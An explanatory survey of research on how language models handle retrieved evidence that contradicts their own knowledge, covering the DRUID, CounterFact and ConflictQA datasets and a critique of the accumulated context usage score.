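# Whether language models stay faithful to retrieved evidence that contradicts them

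## What it means for a model to stay faithful to its evidence

Before a large language model answers a question, a search engine often finds a web page and software copies part of it into the model's input. Usually the text and the model's training lead to the same answer. When they conflict, the model has to draw on one or the other, and the reader may not know which. Researchers have studied these conflicts since at least 2021, first with artificially altered passages and later with real claims from fact-checking websites. Newer models have since replaced most of the ones they tested, so each result applies to particular models at a particular date.

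*A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on the false claim that Sony owns Yahoo! Screen, a video service. With no other text, the model gave "false" a probability of 0.65 and "true" a probability of 0.25. When the researchers added one sentence of evidence that only repeated the claim, the probability of "true" rose to 0.84 and that of "false" fell to 0.05. The model appears to have followed its evidence, and in doing so replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

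### Evidence, memory and conflict

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the practice of searching for relevant text and placing it in a model's input before the model answers. RAG is used because parametric knowledge, which is what a model has stored in its weights during training, is limited to what the training data cover, and some of it is wrong. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 without any passage on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 factual questions, and it got 48.7% of them wrong.

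Evidence is the passage that accompanies a claim or question, although many papers call it "context". A model's prior answer is the one it gives without evidence. A context-memory conflict occurs when the evidence contradicts the prior answer. Two retrieved passages can also contradict each other, which Hagström and colleagues call an inter-context conflict, and this can happen even when the model knows nothing about the subject. The two kinds of conflict often occur together. In DRUID, Hagström and colleagues' collection of fact-checked claims paired with web passages, 451 of 1,329 claims came with at least one supporting passage and at least one opposing passage. A model with a definite prior answer to one of these claims will contradict at least one of its passages.

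For evidence to conflict with a model's prior answer, that answer must also be reasonably steady. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, give the example of a claim that the US national debt rose by 23% under President Obama. Over ten runs without evidence, the model answered "support" five times and "refute" five times. When given a passage with the actual figures, a rise from $10.63 trillion to $19.96 trillion, it answered "refute" in every run. The passage supplied a steady answer more than it overturned one. Another claim was about the graduation rates of high school students arrested on campus. Without evidence, the model answered "support" in all ten runs, each time with a probability above 0.98, but a misleading passage changed all ten answers to "refute". This single example is enough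 to show that a model can abandon a steady prior answer when given contrary evidence.

Researchers deal with unsteady answers in different ways. Xie and colleagues had each model write a passage supporting its answer, showed it that passage, and dropped the question if the answer changed. On PopQA this removed 4.7% of cases for ChatGPT and 16.6% for the open model Vicuna-33B. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, kept an item only if the model gave the same answer under every rewording of the prompt. Sun, Shang and colleagues kept the unsteady cases and analysed them separately. These choices affect what a study measures, since a test restricted to firm prior answers leaves out cases where the model is only guessing.

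### Claims, stances and verdicts

Much of the recent work uses claim verification, in which a system decides whether a claim is true with the help of outside evidence. The task suits the study of conflict because people have actually made the claims, searches return the kind of untidy text a deployed system would have to handle, and the answers are limited to a few labels that a program can count. Hagström and colleagues caution that it is unclear how far findings from claim verification carry over to other uses of RAG, such as question answering.

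These datasets label each passage with a stance and each claim with a verdict, and the two are easy to confuse. The stance is whether the passage supports the claim, refutes it, or is insufficient to settle it. The verdict is the fact-checker's judgement of whether the claim is true. A claim has one verdict, but it can have many passages with different stances. In the Yahoo! Screen case, the stance is "supports" and the verdict is "false", and the two labels are consistent. A test that used the verdict as the right answer for every passage would penalise a model for reading a mistaken passage accurately.

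### Faithfulness and correctness

A model's answer is faithful if it agrees with the evidence, whether or not the evidence is true, and correct if it agrees with the facts. Two questions from Xie and colleagues illustrate the difference. ChatGPT's prior answer for the capital of the Kingdom of France was Paris, and the researchers had it write a passage in favour of Néma, a town in Mauritania, so an answer faithful to that passage would be wrong. For the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, ChatGPT wrongly answered Martin Ransohoff, and the opposing passage correctly credited Otto Preminger, so a faithful answer would be correct. ChatGPT also wrote passages supporting its prior answers, and an answer faithful to those would be correct for the first question and wrong for the second.

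| | Evidence right | Evidence wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prior answer right | Model: Paris. Passage: Paris. No conflict; a faithful answer is correct. | Model: Paris. Passage: Néma. Conflict; a faithful answer is incorrect. |
| Prior answer wrong | Model: Ransohoff. Passage: Preminger. Conflict; a faithful answer is correct. | Model: Ransohoff. Passage: Ransohoff. No conflict; a faithful answer is incorrect. |

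When a claim is simply true or false, the model and the evidence can conflict only if exactly one of them is right, because two wrong answers would be the same. On an open question, they can disagree and both be wrong, for example if each credited *The Cardinal* to a different wrong producer. Sun, Shang and colleagues exclude all cases in which both are wrong, reasoning that neither source could lead to a correct verdict.

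A model shows persistence when it keeps a correct prior answer despite wrong evidence, as with Paris, and correction when it drops a wrong prior answer for correct evidence, as with Ransohoff. It can't do both by always following its evidence, which rules out persistence, or by always ignoring it, which rules out correction. A score that measured only faithfulness would still rate a model that always follows its evidence as perfect, which is why researchers disagree about how to score a model that answers Paris.

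### Three requests that look alike

Part of that disagreement comes from unclear instructions. Suppose a user supplies the sentence about Yahoo! Screen and asks whether it supports the claim that Sony is the owner. The answer is yes, regardless of the model's own knowledge of the company. The question is about the passage's stance, which doesn't depend on whether the passage is true.

If the user asks whether the claim is true, given the passage, the word "given" has two readings. It may mean that the model should treat the passage as settled, and then the answer is again yes. It may also mean that the model should weigh the passage along with everything else it has learned, and then "no" is a reasonable answer and, in this case, the correct one. Many prompts are ambiguous between the two.

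A user may also want the model only to report the passage's content. The model can then write that, according to the passage, Sony owns Yahoo! Screen, and add that this is wrong. That answer is both faithful and correct, and a single true-or-false label could not record both.

Published tests do not always separate these requests. Hagström and colleagues tuned a prompt for each model to find the wording that led it to use the evidence most. Llama's tuned prompt asks whether a claim is true or false when there is no evidence, but whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim when there is some. So in the Yahoo! Screen case, the 0.65 is an answer about who owns the service, while the 0.84 is probably an answer about what the sentence says. Llama may have read the sentence accurately without changing its answer about ownership. The other model in the study, Pythia 6.9B, got a true-or-false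 question both with and without evidence. With the evidence, its probability for "false" fell from 0.51 to 0.12, but most of that probability moved to "none", the option for not being able to answer, and "true" fell from 0.42 to 0.36. The two models differ in too many other ways for the wording to explain the contrast, but the different wording does make them harder to compare.

Sun, Bai and Dredze tested the effect of the request by keeping the facts fixed and changing the task. For example, if a model's prior answer is that boulders from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction attributes them to the pull of Mars's gravity, and an implausible one to a dance party. The researchers tested five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters from the Mistral, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families. Contradictions made little difference when the models had to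 copy out the sentence that answered the question. When the models had to answer from the passage alone, plausible contradictions lowered accuracy and implausible ones lowered it further. Contradictory passages also lowered accuracy when the models were told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, but in this case plausible contradictions lowered it more. A model can therefore copy a statement accurately and still fail to answer from it, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about another.

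Changing only the label words may not show a model which request is meant. Sun, Shang and colleagues tried ten sets of labels, including "true/false", "support/refute" and "accurate/inaccurate", on Mistral-7B with a sample of 500 claims. The model's answers were nearly the same across all ten, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Early history, 2021 to 2023

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) tested models on passages in which the answer to a question had been replaced with another name. When a passage about the First World War was changed to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan, the model still answered "Germany". The models were versions of T5, an earlier Google language model, further trained to answer questions from a single retrieved passage. The paper measured reliance on memory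 with the memorization ratio, M = p_o / (p_o + p_s), where p_o is the share of original answers and p_s the share of substituted ones. Models trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time. On familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model to 50% or more for the largest.

Two years later, Xie and colleagues obtained nearly the opposite result with eight newer models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. They had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting a different answer, whereas Longpre and colleagues had edited an existing one. When models saw two such passages and none supporting their own answer, the memorization ratio on PopQA was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. When one passage supported each answer, the ratios rose to 43.0% and 65.4%. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The term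 fits GPT-4 better than ChatGPT, which still chose the opposing answer more often than its own.

### Why the two results are compatible

The best evidence on this point comes from Xie and colleagues, who also ran the older name-swapping method on their newer models. The same models that followed the newly written passages mostly repeated their prior answers when the passage had only a swapped name. One such passage called London the capital of the United States but also mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." A swap changes the answer but leaves the surrounding text, which still points to the original. The problem is content more than grammar, since Longpre and colleagues checked their swapped passages by hand and judged 84% of them fluent, against 98% of the originals.

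Training accounts for some of the difference too. The T5 models had been trained to answer questions from retrieved passages that did not always contain the answer, which encouraged reliance on memory. Longpre and colleagues found that training on passages that always contained the answer kept the memorization ratio very low. They also found that the ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had never appeared there. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, likewise attributed the effect almost entirely to this last stage of training, and found little of it when the model received several passages instead of one. The 2021 result is therefore mainly about specialised models repeating answers from their recent training, and is a poor guide to how a general-purpose chatbot treats a well-written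 page.

The two groups also judged models differently in the cell of the table where the model is right and the evidence is wrong. Longpre and colleagues thought a model that answered "Germany" was relying too much on memory and should have answered "Taiwan". Xie and colleagues warned that models which follow a false passage are "easily deceived".

Newer models still respond differently to crude and convincing evidence. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (November 2026), Luo, Rath and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They took multiple-choice questions that all five models answered correctly without help and added a passage supporting a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer in most cases on every dataset except FaithEval, whose passages contradict common knowledge outright. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 kept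 their original answers most often. Only about a third of all responses mentioned the conflict.

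## How fact-checks are turned into claim-evidence tests

Researchers can control what a model reads by writing misleading passages, but these may not resemble the text that a search engine returns. Fact-checking websites are a more natural source of conflicting evidence. According to *From Articles to Premises* (2026), a fact-check article contains the claim, background, a discussion of the evidence and a verdict, all in unstructured prose. To turn this into a test, researchers have to separate the evidence from the verdict so that the model can't just repeat the verdict. The remaining text may not be enough to settle the claim.

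Hagström and colleagues published their dataset, DRUID, in December 2024. The name is short for "Dataset of Retrieved Unreliable, Insufficient and Difficult-to-understand contexts".

### Choosing the claims

The researchers collected English-language claims through Google's Fact Check API, which gives programs access to published fact-checks. The fact-checks came from PolitiFact and Check Your Fact in the United States, FactCheckNI in Northern Ireland, Factly in India, the Sri Lankan site of Fact Crescendo, and a group of related science sites that includes Climate Feedback and Health Feedback. The researchers also took 224 claims from BorderLines, a research dataset about territorial disputes, such as the claim that Sapodilla Cay is a territory of Guatemala.

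Fact-checkers mostly choose claims that turn out to be false. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, collected 20,274 PolitiFact fact-checks and found that fewer than 10% of the claims checked in 2021 were correct. A random sample would therefore contain few true claims. Hagström and colleagues tried to balance DRUID by source, then by verdict, and then by whether the claim dated from before or after 2023, since newer claims are less likely to appear in a model's training data. They couldn't find enough claims of some kinds, so the balance is only approximate. They also removed every claim that mentioned a photo or video, because the test uses only text.

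Each site has its own verdicts, which the researchers mapped to three labels. "Correct" and "accurate with consideration" became True. "Mostly accurate", "partly true" and "half true" became Half-true, while "inaccurate", "misleading" and "flawed reasoning" became False. They dropped claims with any other label, including PolitiFact's "Pants on Fire", so DRUID lacks the claims that PolitiFact rated most harshly. The False category is also rather broad, since a misleading claim can be literally true but leave out something important.

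### Finding and labelling the evidence

For each claim, the researchers gathered web passages in five steps:

1. They searched for the claim on Google and Bing in October 2024, took the top 20 results from each and removed duplicates.
2. They split each page into chunks of up to 200 words, keeping shorter paragraphs whole.
3. They deleted sentences that nearly repeated the claim, because the next step otherwise tended to pick passages that did little else.
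4. They scored each chunk with a reranker from the company Cohere, a model that estimates how relevant a text is to a query.
5. They chose the four pages with the highest-scoring chunks and joined up to three chunks from each page into a passage of at most 300 words.

DRUID also includes the fact-checker's own summary of the article, where one exists, for a total of up to five passages per claim. A passage can be a set of excerpts from different parts of a page, with "[...]" marking the gaps.

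Two paid crowd workers labelled each passage. They first decided whether it was relevant to the claim, then labelled its stance as "supports", "refutes" or one of four kinds of "insufficient". Their instructions were to use only the claim, the passage and their dates, and to ignore anything else they knew. For the claim that the First Amendment does not protect hate speech, a passage containing only the words "This claim is false" counts as refuting. A report that someone made the claim on Facebook counts as insufficient, because it gives no reason to believe the claim. A passage supports a claim with several parts only if it supports all of them, but it refutes the claim if it refutes any one of them.

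The resulting dataset has 1,329 claims and 5,490 claim-evidence pairs. The evidence refutes the claim in 1,760 pairs and supports it in 909. In another 2,730, about half the total, it is insufficient to do either, even though the researchers used two commercial search engines and a reranker to find it. The other 91 passages are irrelevant. The insufficient group contains 1,078 neutral passages, 685 that lean towards support, 557 that lean towards refutation and 410 that contradict themselves. The researchers also released DRUID+, a larger set of 2,005 claims and 48,517 pairs without the manual stance labels.

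### How the synthetic tests differ

Hagström and colleagues compared DRUID with two widely used synthetic datasets, CounterFact and ConflictQA, after rewriting both as claims with evidence. One item from each looks like this:

| | CounterFact | ConflictQA |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Geoffrey Hinton is employed by BBC. | George Rankin is a lawyer. |
| Supporting evidence | Geoffrey Hinton is employed by BBC. | An invented profile of a Harvard Law School graduate who is now a partner at a top law firm |
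| Refuting evidence | Geoffrey Hinton is employed by Google. | A biography of Major General George James Rankin (1887–1957), an Australian soldier and politician |

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) originally used CounterFact to test whether editing a model had changed a stored fact or only the model's choice of words. Each of the dataset's 21,919 records pairs a correct answer with a false one. According to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), the facts come from Wikidata, a public database, and an earlier dataset called ParaRel.

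Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used these records to build 10,000 conflicts. A typical prompt for the model to complete is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They kept an item only if the model gave the right answer without the false statement and that answer was a single token, the unit of text a model processes. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, ranked the false answer above the right one in 96% of cases. Because the prompt opens with "Redefine", a model that gives the false answer is arguably following instructions. The rewritten version drops that word and has the model judge the claim instead.

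Xie and colleagues built the ConflictQA dataset from PopQA questions, with one passage supporting the model's prior answer and another supporting an opposing answer. If the prior answer was wrong, they used the correct answer from PopQA as the opposing one, and if it was right, they used a false answer of the same type. They dropped unstable answers and questions for which either passage failed to support its answer. Of 14,267 questions, 8,027 remained for Llama 2 7B, the model whose answers serve as the claims in Hagström and colleagues' comparison. Some of the evidence, including the Rankin biography, comes from Wikipedia.

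The two datasets therefore test somewhat different things. In CounterFact, evidence that contradicts what the model knows is false by design, so a model that resists it shows persistence. In ConflictQA, the opposing evidence is often true, because Llama 2 7B answered 75.9% of the original questions wrongly. A model that shares Llama 2's mistake and gives it up shows correction. Averaging over both datasets would mix a behaviour most users want with one most do not.

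No human readers labelled the stances in either dataset. Hagström and colleagues inferred them from how each item was made, which is safe for CounterFact's single sentences but less so for ConflictQA's longer passages. One ConflictQA claim is that the Canadian women's national field hockey team plays field hockey. Its "refuting" passage says the team plays football "as well", which does not contradict the claim. Another claim places Domašov in the Czech Republic, but its "supporting" passage lists countries with communities of an organisation called Miles Jesu and never mentions Domašov. Given this passage, Llama 3.1 8B moved much of its probability from "true" to "none". That seems a reasonable response to an irrelevant passage, but the label makes it count as a failure to follow the evidence. Such errors may well be rare, since Xie and colleagues found their automatic filter 99% accurate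 on 200 examples, and Hagström and colleagues picked these two items because the models scored badly on them. But the errors would be most common among the items on which a model seems to ignore its evidence.

The text itself also differs:

| | CounterFact | ConflictQA | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-evidence pairs | 20,000 | 16,046 | 5,490 |
| Average claim length, in characters | 45 | 44 | 89 |
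| Average evidence length, in characters | 45 | 570 | 745 |
| Evidence that repeats the claim word for word | 50.00% | 5.55% | 4.57% |
| Evidence with hedging words | 0.06% | 15.34% | 36.54% |
| Average perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B | 172.9 | 7.6 | 16.1 |

Perplexity measures how unlikely a model would be to write a given text. CounterFact's odd statements have by far the highest average, although a standard deviation of 538 suggests that some extreme items account for much of it. ConflictQA has the lowest, probably because language models wrote much of its evidence. DRUID falls between them, and its passages are longer and contain more hedging than those in either. CounterFact has a 50% repetition rate because one of the two passages for every claim is the claim itself. DRUID's rate is low partly because the researchers had deleted sentences that nearly repeated the claim.

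### How often the evidence contradicts the model

Hagström and colleagues concluded that context-memory conflicts are less common in real retrieved text than in synthetic datasets. In their main comparison, the evidence contradicted Llama 3.1 8B's prior answer for 97.41% of supporting passages in CounterFact, 71.16% of refuting passages in ConflictQA and 58.09% of supporting passages in DRUID. These three numbers do not belong on one scale, because the ConflictQA figure is for a different stance. The full results look quite different:

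| Share of evidence that contradicts Llama 3.1 8B's prior answer | Supporting evidence | Refuting evidence | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 97.41% | 2.59% | 50.0% |
| ConflictQA | 28.83% | 71.16% | 50.0% |
| DRUID | 58.09% | 7.10% | 24.5% |

The last column follows from the researchers' published counts. In both synthetic datasets, every claim has one supporting and one refuting passage, so one of the two contradicts the model whether it thinks the claim is true or false. Half of all pairs are therefore conflicts, whatever the model knows. The 97.41% for CounterFact means only that Llama called 97.41% of the false claims false.

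In DRUID, the number of passages supporting or refuting claims depends on what the search found. Llama's prior answer conflicted with 653 of the 2,669 passages that clearly supported or refuted a claim, or about 24%. The researchers' conclusion therefore holds up on a fairer comparison, but the 50% figure it starts from comes from the design of the synthetic datasets.

The DRUID figures also depend on Llama's tendency to answer "false". Its prior answer was "false" for 92% of the pairs with refuting evidence and 58% of those with supporting evidence. Some of this surely reflects knowledge, since most fact-checked claims are false. But a model that knew nothing about the subjects and called every claim false would conflict with all of the supporting evidence and none of the refuting evidence. Pythia 6.9B favored one answer less strongly, and its prior answers conflicted with 35.75% of the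 supporting passages and 25.28% of the refuting ones.

Pythia's results on CounterFact raise a further doubt about what counts as a prior answer. Hagström and colleagues used the version of the dataset made for this model, which should contain only facts that Pythia can complete correctly. Yet it answered "true" when asked about 59.57% of the false claims. Pythia could apparently complete a sentence about Hinton's employer with "Google" and still answer "true" to the claim that he worked for the BBC. The researchers maintain that rewriting the items as claims loses no information, and they found that switching off certain parts of Pythia's network had much the same effect in both formats. This is some evidence that Pythia processes the two formats similarly, but its answers did not carry over between them.

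### When the evidence gives the verdict away

Many passages in DRUID come from people who had already investigated the claim. Of all passages, 50.26% were published after the claim, and 41.44% come from fact-checking sites. Summaries of the original fact-checks make up 17.21% of all passages, so about another quarter is fact-checking text that the search engines found. The researchers required at least two passages per claim from before its publication, but each claim could have up to five passages, so later ones could still be the majority.

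One claim in DRUID is that the sister of Dhirendra Shastri, an Indian religious figure, is marrying a Muslim man. The refuting passage states that it is a fact-checking article, that the sister married a Hindu man in 2015, and that the viral photo shows an actress and her husband. A model can judge the claim correctly by accepting the article's conclusion, without weighing any evidence.

Such passages are hard to avoid because there may be nothing that refutes a claim until a fact-check appears. Glockner and colleagues cite a claim that COVID-19 vaccine production could kill half a million sharks. No one had published a denial, since no one had reason to. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to a false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, an oil harvested from sharks. Of the 75 false claims that Glockner and colleagues studied, fact-checkers had refuted only 20 with evidence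 that directly contradicted the claim. For 49 of the 75, fact-checkers needed to know where the claim came from. A dataset that excluded all later evidence would lose much of its refuting material.

This is a serious flaw if the test is meant to show whether a system can check a new claim. Glockner and colleagues showed that models trained on an earlier dataset, MultiFC, relied on leaked evidence of this kind. The flaw is less serious for studying faithfulness, because a chatbot that searches the web for an old rumour will also find fact-checks, and it is worth testing whether it follows them. But the results then apply mainly to text that openly argues for a verdict.

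DRUID also contains less evidence from unreliable sources than the word "unreliable" in its name suggests. The ratings organisation Media Bias/Fact Check lists the sources of 3.50% of its passages as satirical, conspiratorial or otherwise questionable, though the lists had no information for 26% of passages. Reliable sites can also be wrong, but DRUID is better suited to testing whether models follow ordinary web text than whether they resist disinformation.

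### Language, annotators and agreement

Every claim and passage in DRUID is in English, so results on it may not hold for other languages. The annotators all had at least an undergraduate degree and were British, American or Irish nationals, although many of the claims concern India and Sri Lanka. Hagström and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced cultural bias into the labels.

Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.71 overall, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, and ranged from 0.50 to 0.80 across the claim sources. The labels are usable at this level, but in some cases where a model seems to depart from its evidence, people will disagree about the evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) compared systems on several fact-checking datasets and attributed most of their failures to problems with the annotations. It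 warns that an accuracy gap of less than 5 percentage points may be label noise. Small differences between models on DRUID probably deserve the same caution.

### FEVER, VitaminC and AVeriTeC

Older datasets have cleaner labels but less natural claims. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built FEVER by having annotators write claims from Wikipedia sentences and then alter them, for example by negating them or swapping a name. Other annotators judged the resulting 185,445 claims against the introductions of Wikipedia pages. FEVER is far larger than DRUID, but its claims were not ones people had made outside the dataset, and its evidence is tidy encyclopedia text.

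But its labelling rules are stricter than ConflictQA's. A sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because a person can have two nationalities. By the same standard, a biography that describes George Rankin as a soldier and politician would not refute the claim that he is a lawyer.

*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) added closely matched evidence with VitaminC, a dataset of over 400,000 claim-evidence pairs. The pairs are built from more than 100,000 Wikipedia revisions that changed a fact, along with some artificial revisions. The same claim can appear with two nearly identical passages, only one of which supports it, so a model that answers from memory will get one of the pairs wrong. VitaminC therefore tests more directly than DRUID whether a model uses its evidence, but again the claims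 are synthetic and the text comes from Wikipedia.

AVeriTeC's material is the closest to DRUID's. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) had annotators reconstruct the investigations of 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations as questions and answers, then give a verdict on each claim. The annotators could read the fact-check but not cite it, and their search tool showed only pages dated before the claim. Another annotator, who had not seen the fact-check, then gave a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both steps, and a second disagreement removed the claim. These precautions reduced leakage a good deal. In the development set, about 6% of answers came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had already checked the same claim.

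AVeriTeC has two drawbacks for testing faithfulness. Each verdict covers all the evidence for a claim, so individual passages have no stance labels. And because people selected the evidence with access to the fact-check, it contains little of the weak or half-relevant text that makes up much of DRUID.

AVeriTeC has a separate verdict that covers both conflicting evidence and claims that are technically true but misleading. DRUID would count the misleading claims as False if the fact-checker had called them misleading. Systems handle AVeriTeC's category badly. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with retrieved evidence scored 0.82 on refuted claims and 0.00 on conflicting ones, and suggests that the category is poorly defined.

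*CoVer* (2026) describes part of a newer dataset, ContraNote, that labels which of several conflicting pieces of evidence should take priority. DRUID has no such label, even though about a third of its claims have passages both for and against them.

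## Measuring how far a piece of evidence moves a model

The simplest way to measure the effect of evidence is to count how often a model's answer changes, but this misses shifts in probability that leave the answer the same, such as when a passage lowers the probability of "true" from 0.95 to 0.55. Hagström and colleagues therefore used the probabilities themselves.

Earlier researchers had also used probabilities, but Hagström and colleagues criticised how they did so. Some compared the model's whole output with and without the passage. LUMINA, a method that Yeh and colleagues published in 2026, includes a recent score of this kind. According to *SELD* (2026), a paper about evidence that goes missing when software compresses a text, the score is a distance between two output distributions. Because a distance has no direction, a model that moves towards the passage can get the same score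 as one that moves away from it. Other researchers tracked the logit of a single word, which is the raw number a model computes before converting it to a probability. Logits have no common scale, so they are hard to compare across models.

Hagström and colleagues designed accumulated context usage (ACU) to have both a direction and a common scale. It also needs no second model to grade the answers. Sun and colleagues warn that such a model may be biased by its own knowledge.

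### From probabilities to a score

The model judges each claim twice, once alone and once with the evidence. It can answer "true", "false" or "none", and the researchers record the probability of each answer. If P₀ is the probability of an answer without evidence and P₁ its probability with evidence, the rescaled change Δ is:

- Δ = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − P₀) if the probability rises or stays the same
- Δ = (P₁ − P₀) / P₀ if it falls

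A rise or fall is thus a share of the largest change possible in that direction. Going from 0.60 to 0.80 counts as 0.5, and so does going from 0.90 to 0.95. Without this step, a model that was already confident could show only a very small rise after seeing evidence that agreed with it.

Each change then gets a sign, D, which depends on the stance of the evidence. Supporting evidence should raise "true" and lower the other two answers, so D is +1 for "true" and −1 for "false" and "none". Refuting evidence should raise only "false". If the evidence is insufficient, "none" should rise, and if it also leans one way, both "none" and the answer it leans towards should rise. The score is the average of the three signed changes:

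ACU = [D(true) × Δ(true) + D(false) × Δ(false) + D(none) × Δ(none)] / 3

One of the paper's examples is the CounterFact claim that the Danish Outdoor Council is headquartered in Perth. The evidence puts the headquarters in Copenhagen, so its stance is "refutes". Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities changed as follows:

| Answer | Without evidence | With evidence | Rescaled change | Sign | Signed change |
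|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.15 / 0.31 = 0.48 | + | 0.48 |
| None | 0.17 | 0.15 | −0.02 / 0.17 = −0.12 | − | 0.12 |
| True | 0.14 | 0.01 | −0.13 / 0.14 = −0.93 | − | 0.93 |

The signed changes add up to 1.53, an average of 0.51. About 60% of the total comes from "true", which started at a probability of only 0.14. This is a side effect of the rescaling, because a small probability can easily lose most of its value. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as a fall from 0.80 to 0.40.

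The example also involves no context-memory conflict. Llama's most likely answer was already "false", and the evidence raised the probability of that answer. ACU counts this in the same way as a change of answer, so a high average doesn't show that a model gives up its prior answers.

### The published scores are sums

For the Danish Outdoor Council, the paper lists a score of 1.51, which is close to the sum of the changes and about three times their average. By the paper's own formula the score can't exceed 1. Other examples, recalculated from the published probabilities for Llama, show the same pattern:

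| Claim | Stance of the evidence | Sum of signed changes | Average | Score in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish Outdoor Council is headquartered in Perth | Refutes | 1.53 | 0.51 | 1.51 |
| Sony owns Yahoo! Screen | Supports | 1.81 | 0.60 | 1.77 |
| Douglas developed the iPad | Supports | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Airbus produced the Honda SFX | Refutes | −0.73 | −0.24 | −0.73 |
| Sapodilla Cay is a territory of Guatemala | Insufficient (neutral) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
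| CO2 is increasing faster than in the last 50,000 years | Supports | −1.10 | −0.37 | −1.09 |

The differences are small enough to come from rounding the probabilities to two decimals. The paper's average scores are also sums. For refuting evidence in DRUID, Llama's average changes in the desired directions are 0.35, 0.22 and 0.71, which add up to the listed score of 1.28. One of the paper's chart captions also gives the range as −3 to 3, whereas the main text gives it as −1 to 1.

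The slip doesn't affect comparisons within the paper, because every score is too large by the same factor. But it could make Llama's DRUID score of 0.84 look close to the maximum, which is 3 rather than 1. The equivalent average is 0.28. All scores below are the published sums.

The ceiling is lower still for evidence that is insufficient but leans one way. Such evidence should raise the probabilities of two answers together, and they can't both approach certainty. The two increases can contribute at most 1 in total, which limits the sum to 2. A score of 0.40 is therefore somewhat better for such evidence than for evidence with a clear stance.

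### What a negative score means

A negative score means that the probabilities moved, on balance, away from the stance of the evidence. Hagström and colleagues call this context repulsion, although a score can be negative without the model moving toward the opposite view. In one example, the evidence contradicted a claim about Airbus by naming Honda as the producer of the Honda SFX. Llama's probability for "false" fell from 0.64 to 0.37, but its probability for "true" stayed at 0.20, while "none" rose from 0.16 to 0.42.

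The carbon dioxide claim is a better example of repulsion. The evidence passage explicitly describes the claim as accurate and cites ice-core data, yet Llama's probability for "true" fell from 0.67 to 0.26, and both "false" and "none" rose by about 0.2. Pythia 6.9B's probabilities also moved the wrong way for all three answers, with a score of −0.86. The passage ends with a question about what sparked the claim, wording more typical of debunking articles, but the researchers didn't test whether this was the cause.

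Positive scores can also be misleading. In the Yahoo! Screen case, Pythia scored 0.16 with supporting evidence even though its probability for "true" fell. Its probability for "false" fell more, which outweighed the fall in "true" and the rise in "none".

### Results for Llama and Pythia

Hagström and colleagues presented their results at the ACL conference in July 2025. Both models were already a year or more old by then, and both are small. With the prompts that the researchers had tuned for each model, the average scores were:

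| | Llama, supporting evidence | Llama, refuting evidence | Llama, all evidence | Pythia, supporting evidence | Pythia, refuting evidence | Pythia, all evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 1.10 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.19 | −0.30 | −0.05 |
| ConflictQA | 1.65 | −0.22 | 0.71 | 1.75 | −0.66 | 0.55 |
| DRUID | 0.39 | 1.28 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The DRUID figures for all evidence include the insufficient passages, which make up half of that dataset.

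On both synthetic datasets, the models followed supporting evidence much more than refuting evidence. For ConflictQA, the researchers point out that language models wrote the claims and some of the supporting passages, and such text tends to agree with what models have already learned. The CounterFact result is harder to explain because the refuting evidence is true and should match the model's memory. The researchers suggest that the dataset's odd sentences confuse the models.

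Some of the apparent weakness on refuting evidence in CounterFact may also come from labels that treat a different fact as a contradiction. One claim is that an athlete named Paige plays professional basketball, and the evidence labeled as refuting this gives the sport as baseball. Llama's probability for "none" rose from 0.10 to 0.39, for a score of only 0.04. But playing baseball doesn't rule out playing basketball, and under the strict rules of the FEVER dataset "none" would arguably be the right answer.

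Pythia's scores on ConflictQA are even harder to interpret, because it seems to have answered "true" almost whenever it saw a passage. It answered "true" for 99% of claims with supporting evidence and 97% with refuting evidence. This produces a high score for supporting evidence (1.75, the highest in the table) and a negative one for refuting evidence, but we can learn little from either score about whether Pythia used what the passage said.

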